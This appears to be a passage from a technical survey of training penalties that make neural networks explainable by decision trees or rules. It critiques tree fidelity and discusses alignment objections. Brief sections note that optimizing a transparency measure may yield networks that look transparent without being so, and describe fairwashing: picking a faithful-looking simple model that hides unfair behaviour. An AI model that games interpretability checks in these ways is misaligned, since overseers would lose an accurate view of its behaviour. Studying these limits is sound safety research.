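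## What other training methods push a network toward a small tree or rule set?

Tree regularization needs a path-length estimator because the size of a tree is not differentiable. Other researchers have also sought networks that a few simple rules can describe, but using penalties that are easier to train with. One group penalizes the network's weights, and several others penalize the gap between the network's predictions and those of a simpler model.

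### Sparse weights that point in different directions

*Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (Schaaf, Huber and Maucher, 2019) starts from the geometry of a single first-layer unit. The unit computes a weighted sum of the features, and the points where this sum equals a fixed value form a straight border. If only one weight is nonzero, the border is axis-aligned, like the border set by a test in a decision tree.

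An L1 penalty encourages this by setting many weights to zero, but it may leave a lot of units that all use the same feature. Schaaf and colleagues therefore add a second penalty, which pushes the units' weights to point in perpendicular (orthogonal) directions:

λ₁ × Σ |W| + λ₂ × Σ |WᵀW − I|

W is the weight matrix for one layer, with a column for each unit, and both sums run over all entries and all layers. Each off-diagonal entry of WᵀW is 0 if the two units' columns are perpendicular, and each diagonal entry is a column's squared length. I has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the second term is 0 when all the columns are perpendicular to each other and have length 1.

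With two features and two units, the terms (before multiplying by λ₁ and λ₂) look like this:

| Weights of unit 1 | Weights of unit 2 | L1 term | Orthogonal term |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 2.8 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 2 |

In the first row, both units use the same feature. In the second row, they differ, but both borders are slanted. The third row, with one feature per unit, has the lowest total if λ₁ is smaller than λ₂. Otherwise, the total is lower with both units switched off, as in the last row.

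This penalty depends only on the weights, so training can compute its gradient exactly without fitting any trees. CART fits a tree only once, at the end. But the penalty doesn't measure the size of that tree. Even if each first-layer unit uses only one feature, later layers add up the units' outputs, so the network can still learn a slanted decision boundary that needs a large tree.

### A direct comparison with tree regularization

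Schaaf and colleagues compared the two penalties on the U-shaped border from *Beyond Sparsity* and planned to do the same on seven public datasets with 150 to 100,000 rows. On the U-shaped border, only tree regularization produced accurate networks with short trees. The L1-orthogonal networks also had short trees, but their AUCs were low.

They blame the small number of features, which leaves few combinations to exploit, and a border that isn't parallel to the axes. The network's width may also have mattered. Its first layer has 100 units, but at most two directions in a plane can be perpendicular to each other, so training could never remove most of the orthogonal penalty.

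On the Iris data (150 flowers), the two penalties did about equally well. On the other public datasets, the L1-orthogonal penalty gave the best combination of AUC and average path length (APL), although its lead over plain L1 was small on the breast cancer data.

Schaaf and colleagues could not get tree regularization to work on five of the seven public datasets, because the APL didn't fall as they raised λ. They suspect that the target network and the estimator together have too many adjustable weights. They made the comparison before the method was fixed in 2020, so it is stronger evidence against the original version than the current one.

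For each penalty, Schaaf and colleagues took the shortest tree whose network still predicted as well as an unpenalized one, and then measured fidelity on test data over five runs:

| Dataset | L1-orthogonal | L1 | Tree regularization | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped border | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Iris | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Breast cancer | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
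| Diabetes in Pima women | 0.90 | 0.87 | – | 0.86 |
| Titanic survival | 0.94 | 0.93 | – | 0.89 |
| Poisonous mushrooms | 0.98 | 0.98 | – | 0.98 |
| Incomes | 0.95 | 0.95 | – | 0.94 |
| Hospital readmission | 0.92 | – | – | 0.81 |

Where both methods trained, their fidelities are too close to tell apart. The Iris test set has 30 flowers, so the difference of 0.02 is less than one flower per run. The clearest gain is on hospital readmission, where the tree distilled from the unpenalized network gave a different prediction from the network for almost one patient in five.

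The difference in training time is much larger. Tree regularization took 2,842 seconds on the U-shaped border, while the L1-orthogonal penalty took 43. On the breast cancer data, the times were 471 and 6.4 seconds. Tree regularization therefore took about 70 times as long in both cases, whereas the speech and sepsis timings imply that occasional retraining adds only a few percent. An ordinary epoch on a few hundred examples takes almost no time, so fitting trees and training the estimator probably accounted for nearly all of the total.

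An exact gradient did not make the trees stable. Schaaf and colleagues trained ten networks from different random weights and measured the share of test cases on which all ten distilled trees agreed. For Titanic passengers, the share was 100% at an average path length (APL) of 4.7 but 70% when a stronger penalty reduced the APL to 2.4. For incomes, it fell from 92% at an APL of 39 to 82% at 1.7. The readmission data did not follow this pattern, as agreement was lowest (59%) at a medium APL. The results suggest that the variation Wu and colleagues saw between runs doesn't come only from the estimator.

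Schaaf and colleagues also question whether the shortest tree is best. One of their mushroom trees tests only whether the mushroom has no odor, and the network it approximates has an AUC of 0.88. They found a tree with an APL of 6.1 more informative because it showed how several features combine.

### Rules instead of a tree

Marco Huber also worked on a penalty closer in structure to tree regularization. In *Forcing Interpretability for Deep Neural Networks through Rule-based Regularization*, Burkart, Huber and Faller (2019) train a rule-based model alongside the network. They score how explainable the rules are and add a penalty based on that score to the network's prediction loss. On four datasets, they compared this method with unregularized networks and a baseline built on decision trees, and they report competitive accuracy.

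A year later, in *Batch-wise Regularization of Deep Neural Networks for Interpretability* (2020), the group, Burkart, Faller and colleagues, changed the penalty to one that gradient descent can use directly. They use a rule list, a series of if-then rules in a fixed order. Training no longer has to build one rule model after another, a step that also takes up much of the computation in tree regularization. They report high fidelity, and better accuracy than some of their baselines.

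### Penalizing disagreement

When someone fits a tree to a finished network, any mismatch counts as an error in the tree. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026), which fits a shallow tree to the predictions of a graph classifier, calls disagreement "a deficiency of the rules and not of the model". The APL penalty changes the network but doesn't penalize it for disagreeing with the tree.

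In the 2021 conference paper *Global Explanations with Decision Rules*, Nanfack, Temple and Frénay train a network and a set of rules together and directly penalize the mismatch between them, so each adapts to the other. Each rule is a box with a lower and an upper limit for every feature, and each class has two to four boxes. Sharp edges would provide no useful gradient for training, so they replace the edges with steep curves.

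The network minimizes

a × prediction loss + (1 − a) × KL(rules, network)

where a is between 0 and 1. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's probabilities are from those of the rules. If the rules give a patient a 90% chance of "yes" and the network gives 60%, the divergence is 0.23. If both give 90%, it is 0.

Training alternates between the two models:

1. Draw new inputs from the boxes, ten times as many as there are training examples.
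2. Train the network for one epoch, using the true labels for the prediction loss and the new inputs for the divergence.
3. Relabel the training data with the network's answers and adjust the boxes to fit them, in 100 gradient steps.

Nanfack and colleagues limit the second step to one epoch because the boxes become outdated if the network changes too quickly. The path-length estimator has the same weakness. Drawing new inputs is an advantage over the APL, which is computed only on the reference dataset.

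They also don't fix the balance between accuracy and agreement in advance. At every step, the program chooses the value of a that gives the shortest combination of the two gradients. This combination is a direction that improves both terms, if one exists. This saves tuning, but users can't choose to trade accuracy for simpler rules, as they can with λ.

After training, Nanfack and colleagues fitted an ordinary distilled tree to the network and compared it with the distilled tree of a network trained without the rules. These are averages over ten runs, in percent:

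| Dataset | Fidelity, ordinary training | Fidelity, co-training | Network accuracy, ordinary | Network accuracy, co-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 96.0 | 96.5 | 91.0 | 90.7 |
| German credit | 77.3 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 75.7 |
| Ionosphere | 87.3 | 88.9 | 90.6 | 91.0 |
| Gamma rays | 93.3 | 95.6 | 82.8 | 80.6 |
| Diabetes in Pima women | 88.4 | 92.0 | 75.4 | 73.1 |
| Waveform | 80.3 | 80.9 | 86.2 | 86.0 |
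| Wine | 89.2 | 89.7 | 97.5 | 96.9 |

Fidelity rose on all seven datasets, but given the spread between runs, only the gains on credit, gamma rays and Pima diabetes were clearly more than chance. The network lost about two percentage points of accuracy on both gamma rays and Pima diabetes.

The waveform data are the hardest case. The co-trained network has its largest lead there over an ordinary tree grown from the true labels (86.0% against 75.2%), and the distilled tree still disagrees with the network on 19% of inputs. This disagreement is unsurprising, because a network that is much more accurate than a tree must be doing something the tree can't copy. On the gamma-ray data, by contrast, the ordinary tree's accuracy is 82.7%, higher than the co-trained network's.

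Nanfack and colleagues showed a doctor the rules for two more networks, one for heart disease and one for survival after lung surgery. He accepted most of them, but in each set he found one rule unconvincing because he expected it to use other attributes.

A stricter approach is to define the rules in advance. In *Deep Neural Networks Constrained by Decision Rules* (Okajima and Sadamasa, 2019), the network chooses one of these rules and then predicts a label, so every prediction comes with a rule. Nanfack and colleagues object that the rules should come from the network instead, and they make the same objection to the predefined regions of regional tree regularization.

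### Simple only near each input

Lee, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Transparency for Structured Data*, ask for less. They let the network be as complicated as it likes overall, as long as some simple model can imitate it in the neighborhood of each input. They call this simple model a witness. It can be a small tree or a weighted sum, and it can differ from one neighborhood to the next. The objective is

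Σ [loss(yₙ, ŷₙ) + λ × D(xₙ)]

where D(xₙ) is the average disagreement between the network and the best witness over the inputs near xₙ.

This method works with ordinary trees and needs no estimator, because the program fits each tree to the network's current predictions, then holds the tree fixed while moving the network's predictions towards the tree's.

The penalty affects the network only if the neighborhood is large enough. A tree with at most k tests on a path has up to 2ᵏ leaves, so it can match the network's outputs perfectly on any 2ᵏ distinct inputs if its features distinguish them. Lee and colleagues show that the neighborhood needs at least 2ᵏ + 1 inputs for the penalty to constrain the network, which is nine inputs for a tree of depth three.

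They tested the method on Tox21, a collection of 7,831 molecules with 12 kinds of toxicity to predict. The network reads each molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds, while the trees test whether it contains particular chemical fragments. Besides the penalty, they tried a hard limit on disagreement in every neighborhood. Agreement here is the share of pairs of molecules that the network and the trees rank in the same order:

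| Training | AUC of the network | Agreement within neighborhoods | Agreement across the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.815 | 0.735 | 0.922 |
| With the penalty | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.967 |
| With the hard limit | 0.744 | 0.764 | 0.959 |

The penalty improved agreement without lowering the AUC, but the hard limit greatly reduced accuracy and gave almost no further gain in agreement within neighborhoods. A single decision tree for all molecules reached an AUC of only 0.617, so one small global tree would probably have failed on this problem.

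The local trees aren't always small, however. About 40% of the molecules have neighborhoods of two or fewer molecules, where a single test can fit everything and the penalty has no effect. Among the rest, the median neighborhood has 59 molecules, and Lee and colleagues' depth rule allows a tree with up to 32 leaves. When they tried trees three levels shallower, with at most four leaves for that neighborhood, agreement across the test set fell only to 0.958, still above the 0.922 of the ordinary network with the deeper trees.

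*Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Perer and colleagues, 2019) uses weighted sums instead of trees. For each training example, the program makes small random changes to the features, records the network's predictions, and fits a weighted sum to them. The penalty is the average squared error of this fit. An exact formula gives the best-fitting weighted sum, so the program can differentiate through the whole calculation. The program needs more sampled points than features, because otherwise the fit is perfect and the penalty is zero. A version that needs less computation changes only one randomly chosen feature at a time.

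Plumb and colleagues tested this on nine datasets, including one of 515,345 songs and one on deaths in hospital. On the regression tasks, the error of the local explanations fell by at least about a quarter, and often by more than half, while the network's predictions stayed about as accurate or improved. In a user study, people found it easier to use the explanations to change a model's prediction when the network was regularized.

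This penalty can work against tree regularization. Suppose the predicted risks at three evenly spaced values of a feature are 0, 0 and 1, as they could be if a tree's threshold fell between the second and third. No straight line fits these risks, so the penalty is positive, whereas it would be zero for risks of 0, 0.5 and 1. Plumb and colleagues likewise say that tree regularization doesn't solve their problem, because small trees are hard to explain with local weighted sums. They also found that plain L1 and L2 penalties had no effect on interpretability by their measure, although L1 helped on several of the datasets used by Schaaf and colleagues, who measured interpretability differently.

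### Building the tree into the network

All of these penalties let the network's predictions differ from the simple model's if the gain in accuracy is large enough. An architecture can prevent this by making the tree part of the network's calculation. In neural-backed decision trees, as Wu and colleagues describe them, a differentiable decision tree replaces the network's final layer. The tree's inputs are the outputs of the earlier layers, so a doctor could follow its tests but couldn't work out their inputs from a patient's chart. Wu and colleagues consider their soft penalty complementary to this approach.

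*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) covers many other designs of this sort, including soft trees and networks that build rules from small modules. *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks* (2021) produces the most readable result. Its two-layer network translates directly into a set of decision rules, so there is no separate approximation whose fidelity must be measured. The penalty on the number and length of the rules is similar to the APL, but it applies to the model itself. The paper reports predictions comparable to those of random forests and deep networks.

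### The penalties side by side

There is little direct evidence on how these methods compare with tree regularization. Schaaf and colleagues compared their method with it on three small datasets. Lee and colleagues and Nanfack and colleagues did not test against it, and Plumb and colleagues compared their networks mainly with normally trained ones. The networks in these studies are also small, except perhaps the one for molecules.

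| Method | What it penalizes | Can gradient descent use it directly? | Scope | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree regularization (Wu and colleagues) | Path length of the distilled tree | No, it needs an estimator | Global or regional | Image network with about 149,000 weights |
| L1-orthogonal (Schaaf and colleagues) | Large weights and units that overlap | Yes | Global | Hidden layers of 100, 100 and 10 units |
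| Rule-based (Burkart and colleagues) | Rules that are hard to explain | Yes, in the 2020 version | Global | Four datasets in the 2019 version |
| Co-training (Nanfack and colleagues) | Disagreement with a few boxes | Yes, after softening the edges | Global | Four hidden layers, about 120,000 weights |
| Witnesses (Lee and colleagues) | Disagreement with a nearby tree or weighted sum | Yes, while the witness is fixed | Local | Six graph layers with 1,800 hidden dimensions |
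| Explanation quality (Plumb and colleagues) | Error of a nearby weighted sum | Yes | Local | 515,345 songs, on networks that train in minutes |

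## Does the tree describe what the network computes?

A doctor who reads a distilled tree might conclude three things about the network. The first, and the only one Wu and colleagues measured, is that the network gives the same answers as the tree for patients like those in the hospital's records. The second is that they also agree on other inputs, such as a very unusual patient or a real patient with one measurement changed. The third is that the network reaches its answers through the steps in the tree, so that one part of it works out whether the patient is over 65 and another part uses the result.

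### Agreement on test data

Their measure is fidelity, the share of test examples on which the tree and the network agree. These are the results for recurrent networks trained with the global penalty:

| Task | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| Artificial task with 14 features | 0.876 |
| Sepsis, death in hospital | 0.814 |
| Sepsis, death within 90 days | 0.885 |
| Sepsis, ventilation | 0.901 |
| Sepsis, median vasopressor dose | 0.917 |
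| Sepsis, maximum vasopressor dose | 0.926 |
| HIV, low CD4 count | 0.843 |
| HIV, therapy success | 0.876 |
| HIV, death | 0.932 |
| HIV, keeping to medication | 0.901 |
| HIV, onset of AIDS | 0.934 |
| Speech | 0.848 |

For the regional version, fidelity was 0.892 on the bank data, 0.881 on gamma rays, 0.910 on incomes, 0.876 on wine, 0.900 on sepsis and 0.897 on HIV.

The regional trees didn't reach a fidelity of 0.95, although one argument for using them was that a single small tree might never reach it. The global trees average 0.888 on the sepsis outcomes and 0.897 on the HIV outcomes, almost the same as the regional trees. The comparison is rough because the networks and some of the outcomes differ, but it shows no sign that regions made the trees much more faithful.

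### What a constant answer would score

Fidelity, like accuracy, can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. If a network answers "no" 90% of the time, a tree with no tests can reach a fidelity of 0.90 by always answering "no". The same fidelity would be more impressive if the network answered "no" only half the time.

Wu and colleagues don't report this for their test data. But the sepsis trees they print for λ = 2,000 include the network's answers at every leaf, so we can work it out for the data used to fit those trees:

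| Outcome | Constant answer agrees | Printed tree agrees | Reported fidelity on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 65.0% | 97.6% | 81.4% |
| Death within 90 days | 93.6% | 97.9% | 88.5% |
| Ventilation | 85.1% | 98.0% | 90.1% |
| Maximum vasopressor dose | 98.4% | 99.0% | 92.6% |

Cohen's kappa is a standard way to correct for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

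It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement we would expect if the tree and the network were unrelated. For ventilation, suppose both give the common answer 85.1% of the time. By chance, they would both give the common answer in 0.851 × 0.851 = 72.5% of cases and both give the rare one in 0.149 × 0.149 = 2.2%, so chance agreement is 74.7%. With the reported fidelity,

kappa = (0.901 − 0.747) / (1 − 0.747) = 0.61

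The same calculation for death in hospital gives 0.59. The ventilation tree's fidelity is almost nine points higher, but after the correction the two trees are about equally good.

These values only illustrate the problem, because the proportions and the fidelities come from different models and different data. The printed trees describe a network with 100 units, while Wu and colleagues measured fidelity on networks with 50 units, or 20 for the artificial task. For the maximum vasopressor dose, if the tree and the network each gave the rare answer in 1.6% of cases, they could disagree in at most 3.2%, but the reported disagreement is 7.4%. The tree or the 50-unit network must therefore have given the rare answer much more often than 1.6% of the time on the test data.

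We can avoid this mismatch by using only the printed trees and the data they were fitted to. On that data, kappa is 0.92 for ventilation and 0.67 for the maximum vasopressor dose, even though the vasopressor tree has the higher raw agreement. The vasopressor network gives the rare answer for 1,609 hours of patient data, and the tree reproduces it for 1,024 of them. The tree therefore misses more than a third of those hours, which may be the ones a doctor cares about most.

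The regional trees also vary in how well they describe the network. Among the sepsis patients with the most severe organ failure, the printed trees for ventilation and sedation match the network on all 11,903 inputs. Among those with the least severe organ failure, the sedation tree matches the network on 93.4% of inputs, but always answering "no" would match it on 92.2%.

The printed trees' agreement with their network is much higher than the reported fidelities, especially for death in hospital. The trees may match the network better on the data they were fitted to than on new patients, or the 50-unit networks may have been harder to match. Measuring both figures for the same network would settle this.

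The counts printed in the tree for HIV patients' adherence to medication imply that the tree agrees with the network only 63.5% of the time, although the reported fidelity is 0.901. A constant answer would agree 54.0% of the time. Perhaps the counts are true outcomes rather than the network's answers. In the sepsis figure, the "on" and "off" labels are probably swapped for at least three outcomes. As printed, the network predicts death within 90 days for 94% of the hours, and the tree predicts no ventilation for every patient below 14 on the coma scale. Both results make medical sense if the labels are swapped back.

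### Inputs that the data don't contain

The test patients come from the same database as the training patients, so agreement between the tree and the network on them is weak evidence that the two agree on inputs that are rare in that database. Suppose two measurements, A and B, are always both high or both low in the data, and the network uses only A. Testing either one reduces the impurity equally, so CART may produce a tree that tests B and still has a fidelity of 100%. If a new treatment raises B without changing A, the tree and the network will disagree about the patients who receive it.

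This also affects one of the main uses Wu and colleagues propose for a simulatable model, which is letting clinicians see how changing an input changes the output. If a doctor changes B and leaves A alone, the tree's answer changes but the network's doesn't, so the doctor hasn't learned how the network responds. Many medical measurements move together. For example, the printed ventilation tree tests the blood's carbon dioxide content and the vasopressor tree tests its base excess, two measurements that depend on the blood's acid balance.

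It would be easy to measure how often this happens, because a network can label any input. A researcher could take real patient records, change one measurement at a time, and compare the tree's answers with the network's. Some of the altered records would be medically impossible, and disagreement on those hardly matters, but the rest would give a direct estimate of how safe the tree is for "what if" questions. TREPAN and the co-training method of Nanfack and colleagues already generate new inputs when they fit their trees and rules. The reference dataset for the APL could include such inputs too.

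### Two networks can share one tree

Even perfect agreement on every possible input would leave the third conclusion open. The three-test tree from the artificial task answers "yes" when the first and fourth features are on and the fifth is off. One network could compute this in stages, with a hidden unit that is active only when the first and fourth features are both on, and a later unit that combines it with the fifth. Another could use a single unit that answers "yes" when

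first + fourth − fifth > 1.5

where each feature is 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off. The sum is 2 for the "yes" case and at most 1 for the other seven combinations, so both networks give the same answers. They have the same distilled tree, the same APL of 1.63 and therefore the same true penalty. But the second network never works out whether the first and fourth features are both on.

The penalty therefore can't favor the first network over the second. The path-length estimator takes all the weights as input, but any difference between its estimates for these two networks would be an error.

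The order of the tree's tests is also partly arbitrary. A tree that tested the fourth feature before the first would give the same answers. CART's order depends on how common each combination is in the reference dataset, not on the order of calculations inside the network.

The tree also omits the network's probabilities. Wu and colleagues note that a leaf can give a probability, but this is only the share of the network's "yes" answers among the cases in that leaf. If the network gives 1,000 patients a risk of 51% each and they all end up in one leaf, the leaf records 100%, the same as if the network had given each of them 99%.

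The penalty may still simplify the hidden layers indirectly. Training can stop a feature from affecting the answers by shrinking the weights attached to it, so that fewer features matter inside the network too. But training can also leave those weights in place and make their effects cancel out later in the network. Wu and colleagues didn't examine the hidden units, so their experiments don't show which happens.

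### A tree without memory

In most of the medical and speech experiments, the recurrent network can use earlier time steps, but the tree uses only the current one. Suppose two patients have identical measurements now, but one has been stable all day and the other has been getting worse. The network can make different predictions for them, while the tree must make the same one. No test in the tree can correspond to the network's use of earlier measurements, which is the main reason to use a recurrent network.

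Fidelity can still be high, either because history rarely changes the network's answer or because the current measurements reveal most of that history. For example, a patient whose blood pressure was low an hour ago usually has low blood pressure now. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could fit a second tree that also uses measurements from earlier hours. If this tree agreed with the network much more often on test data, the network would be using history that the first tree leaves out.

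### Pixels and boxes

In the image experiments, the tree and the network have different inputs. Wu and colleagues used two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing). They resized each image to 32 by 32 pixels and trained a three-layer network to classify it directly from the 1,024 pixels.

The tree tests the average brightness of rectangular boxes, because tests on single pixels would mean little to anyone. The boxes come from dividing each image into a 2 by 2 grid, then 4 by 4, 8 by 8, 16 by 16 and so on. The first four grids produce 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 averages. Each test compares one average with a threshold, and a person can find the corresponding box on the image.

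They compared L1, L2 and tree penalties at ten strengths from 0 to 1, and also grew ordinary decision trees with different minimum leaf sizes. Without a penalty, the network was more than ten percentage points more accurate than the ordinary trees on both datasets. The L1 and L2 penalties had little effect until they reached a critical strength, at which the network's average path length fell to 0 and its predictions were no better than guessing. The tree penalty traded accuracy for shorter paths more gradually. The network performed like the unpenalized one at low strengths and like an ordinary tree at high strengths. At the strengths in between, where path lengths were low to medium, it was more accurate than any alternative, especially on the clothing dataset.

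These results show that the penalty can shorten the tree even when the tree's inputs are only summaries of the network's inputs. The paper doesn't report fidelity for the images, so we can't tell how well the tree copies the network on them.

Wu and colleagues also drew red boxes on ten randomly chosen images from each dataset to mark the areas that the tree used to classify them. A stronger penalty led to fewer boxes. Many boxes covered curves or other prominent parts of the object, and others covered blank areas, which can help tell a 7 from a 9. The researchers suggest using these pictures to understand the network's decisions.

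But the boxes mark what the tree used, which may differ from what the network used. The network's first layer has a weight for every pixel, so it can respond to patterns that leave the averages unchanged. In the 16 by 16 grid, for example, each box covers four pixels, and its average is the same whichever of the four is bright. A more direct test would replace everything outside the red boxes with a neutral gray and check whether the network gives the same answer. This test would need a comparison with equally large random boxes, since a network may behave oddly on images that are mostly gray.

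### Is imperfect fidelity a flaw?

Wu and colleagues write that perfect agreement between the network and the tree, a fidelity of 1, is "in some sense" undesirable, because they want the network to do better than the tree on inputs that a small tree handles badly. They also point out that anyone can run both models on a patient's data and see whether the predictions agree, which gives "full knowledge" of when the network is making a simulatable prediction.

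The first point is right, but it means the method can't fully provide both of its benefits for the same patient, because the tree doesn't explain the network's answer when that answer is better than the tree's.

The second point goes too far. Running both models does reveal every disagreement about a yes-or-no answer, which can serve as a warning. But agreement is much weaker evidence that the network followed the tree. On the ventilation data, a constant answer agrees with the network 85.1% of the time, but that doesn't make the network's predictions simulatable in those cases. Two models can also agree on a patient for different reasons. The tree might predict "no" because the patient is young, and the network because the patient's kidneys work well. A doctor who overrules the prediction because they distrust the role of age would then be rejecting a reason the network didn't use.

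### The objection from AI alignment

Whether the tree copies the network's steps or only its answers matters even more to researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Matthew Barnett discusses tree regularization from this point of view in *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*. He starts with a problem in Lipton's definition of simulatability. The definition requires that a person be able to work through a model's decision in reasonable time, so the model can't be much more capable than a person. This would rule out a program that plays a game by searching through millions of positions, although people understand very well how such a program works.

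Barnett therefore distinguishes two kinds of simulatability. A model is decision simulatable if a person can step through its procedure and arrive at its output. It is theory simulatable if a person can study the algorithm for a few hours, then carry it out without any access to it, using a pen and blank paper, however long that takes. The search program passes this second test, but a large neural network fails because nobody can memorize its weights, and without them the person wouldn't know what procedure to follow.

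Barnett thinks that tree regularization aims only at decision simulatability and, strictly speaking, doesn't achieve even that. The tree gives a rough idea of why the network made a decision, but without the weights a person can only make "an approximate inference". He considers this useful for people who want to understand particular decisions today. For safety, he thinks that whether a system is following a dangerous policy matters more than why it made a particular decision, and he says that finding this out requires something more powerful and more general. He values the method for the idea of training a network to be interpretable in the first place.

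In the comments, one reader quotes Wu and colleagues' figure of about 85–90% agreement and asks how to interpret what the network does the rest of the time. Barnett replies that he isn't endorsing tree regularization as a safety strategy and hopes instead for penalties that make networks easier to inspect. The reader then asks what happens if something goes wrong in one of the 10–15% of cases where the tree and the network disagree, and Barnett says he has no good answer ready.

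This is a serious problem for safety, because failures may be concentrated in a few rare inputs. If a network behaves dangerously on one input in 10,000 and its tree doesn't reproduce this, fidelity falls by only 0.0001. The test set may not contain such an input at all.

Another reader objects to the distinction itself, arguing that a person couldn't memorize a large decision tree either, so the tree would fail Barnett's test just as a network does. This reader expects any accurate tree for a complex task such as image classification to be large, even with regularization. Barnett agrees that large trees are much less interpretable. Theory simulatability remains somewhat vague, and Barnett says he didn't intend a precise definition. But his conclusion about tree regularization doesn't need one, because it follows from the fact that the tree only approximates the network's answers.

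*Transparency Trichotomy* is harsher. It distinguishes inspecting a finished model, training a model to be transparent, and choosing a transparent architecture. It gives tree regularization as an example that points towards the second approach, but says that the method "does not increase interpretability" and credits the reasons to Alex Flint. It also raises a more general concern based on Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people or programs optimize it. Optimizing an imperfect measure of transparency may produce networks that score well without being transparent. A commenter on the post says that tree regularization uses the wrong measure and that nobody knows what should replace it.

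The worry fits the APL well, because a network can lower its APL by keeping its complexity in groups smaller than the minimum leaf size, and the APL doesn't restrict how the hidden layers produce the network's answers. But "does not increase interpretability" is too strong if interpretability includes being able to predict those answers. A short tree that beats a constant answer on new patients helps with that.

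*An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* describes the kind of model many of these researchers would prefer. Such a model is regularized during training for mechanistic transparency, so that people can understand the algorithm inside it, with little or no loss in performance. The paper also says that tools for achieving transparency should rely on trusted algorithms, not on another opaque machine learning system. Tree regularization partly meets this condition. Its path-length estimator is a neural network, but the estimator only guides training, and CART produces the final tree.

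### How to test the steps

An experiment on the network's hidden units could show whether the network follows the tree's steps. A researcher could train a simple classifier to predict the answer to one of the tree's tests from the hidden units. If the classifier succeeds, the hidden units contain that information, but the network may not use it. To find out, the researcher has to change the hidden units and watch the output.

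An interchange intervention does this by copying part of one calculation into another. Take the three-test tree, and suppose that a researcher thinks a particular hidden unit holds the answer to its second test, "is the fourth feature on?" The researcher chooses two inputs:

| Input | First feature | Fourth feature | Fifth feature | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | on | off | off | no |
| Source | off | on | on | no |

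The researcher then does the following:

1. Run the network on the source input and save the value of the hidden unit.
2. Run the network on the base input, but replace the unit's value with the saved one.
3. Make the same change in the tree, using the source's answer for the second test and the base's answers for the others.

In the tree, the first feature is now on, the fourth is on and the fifth is off, so the answer becomes "yes". If the network's output also changes to "yes", that is strong evidence for the researcher's guess, because neither input gets a "yes" on its own. The output would stay "no" if the unit had no effect on it, or if the unit held the network's final answer for the source input.

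The researcher would repeat this for many pairs of inputs and for every test in the tree, and report how often the network and the tree change in the same way. This measure needs a baseline too, since many swaps should leave the answer unchanged. In a network with many units, some will match a test by chance, so the researcher should choose the units on one set of pairs and check them on another.

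Recurrent networks allow an even simpler experiment, which doesn't require guessing which unit corresponds to which test in the tree. One can take two patients with very similar measurements in the current hour and swap the network's entire memory of their earlier hours. The tree has no memory, so its answers stay the same. Whenever the network's answer changes, it has used something the tree can't represent.

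Wu and colleagues report no tests of this kind in the 2018 or 2021 paper, so their evidence neither supports nor refutes the claim that the networks follow the steps in their trees.

Training could also require the steps to match. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger and colleagues, 2022) turned the swap into a training method called interchange intervention training. The method performs the swap in both the network and a simpler model, and penalizes the network if their outputs differ. Copying a hidden value doesn't block the gradient, so gradient descent can use this penalty directly. Unlike the APL, the penalty would distinguish the two networks above, because only one has a unit that holds an intermediate result.

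Combining this with tree regularization would be difficult in practice because the method needs a fixed list of steps, each assigned to a part of the network, and the distilled tree can change whenever the weights do. A researcher could first train with the APL penalty until the tree stops changing, then freeze the tree and train the network to follow it. The network would probably lose some accuracy because it could no longer reach the same answers by steps other than the tree's.

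### An exact tree exists, but it is enormous

A decision tree can describe a network's calculation exactly if it is allowed to be as large as necessary. Aytekin (2022) makes this point in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*. It is easiest to see in a network whose hidden units are rectified linear units. Each unit outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise, so it is either on or off. Once we know which units are on, the rest of the calculation is a single weighted sum of the features.

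We can turn the network into a tree by testing whether the first unit's weighted sum is positive, then the second's, and so on through the layers. Each leaf holds the weighted sum that applies to that combination of test results. The tree gives the same probabilities as the network for every input, and each test corresponds to a hidden unit.

The network for the U-shaped border has 210 hidden units. If they were all rectified linear units, the exact tree would have paths of up to 210 tests and as many as 2²¹⁰ leaves, or about 10⁶³. Most of those leaves can't be reached. With two features, the first 100 units correspond to 100 straight lines, which divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions instead of 2¹⁰⁰. That is still far too many to read, and the later layers divide them further. Each test also compares a weighted sum with zero, so its boundary is slanted.

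A tree doesn't necessarily explain a network. The exact tree follows the network's steps but is unreadable. The distilled tree is readable because it leaves out most of those steps, some of which may be important.

### How a close copy can mislead

The tree may leave out the very behavior an auditor is looking for. Suppose a bank's network decides on 1,000 loan applications, 100 of them from a minority group. It mostly applies an income threshold, but it also rejects 30 minority applicants whose incomes are above the threshold. A tree with a single test on income agrees with the network on 970 applications, a fidelity of 97%. An auditor who reads only the tree will see the same income rule applied to every applicant.

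Researchers call the deliberate use of such explanations fairwashing. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji et al., 2019) showed that someone can search through many simple rule lists that closely copy an unfair model and present one that looks fair. This works because many different simple models can have almost the same fidelity, just as many networks can have almost the same accuracy.

*Limits to Legibility* makes a similar point with a thought experiment about AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo could easily produce a few sequences of moves that seem to explain its network's judgment of a position. If it chose those sequences because they agreed with the network, they might convince a player, but the player would gain only a "completely superficial understanding" of the judgment. The argument applies to any explanation chosen because it agrees with a model's answers.

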